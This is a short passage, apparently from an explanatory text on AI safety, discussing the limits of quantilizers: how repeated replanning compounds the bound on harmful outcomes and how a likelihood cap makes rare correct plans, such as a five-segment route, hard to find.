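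Replanning weakens the guarantee too. If each plan can raise the chance of a harmful outcome tenfold, two decisions can raise it a hundredfold, and after many decisions the limit is too loose to be useful. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A planner that chose one route and followed it for the whole episode would keep the tenfold limit, but it could not correct its mistakes.

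A cap also excludes some of the tasks that make planning worthwhile. In the earlier example of a route with five segments, the prior produced a correct plan about once in 3,125 samples. If the planner can make any plan at most 50 times as likely as it is under the prior, it would find that route at most 1.6% of the time.
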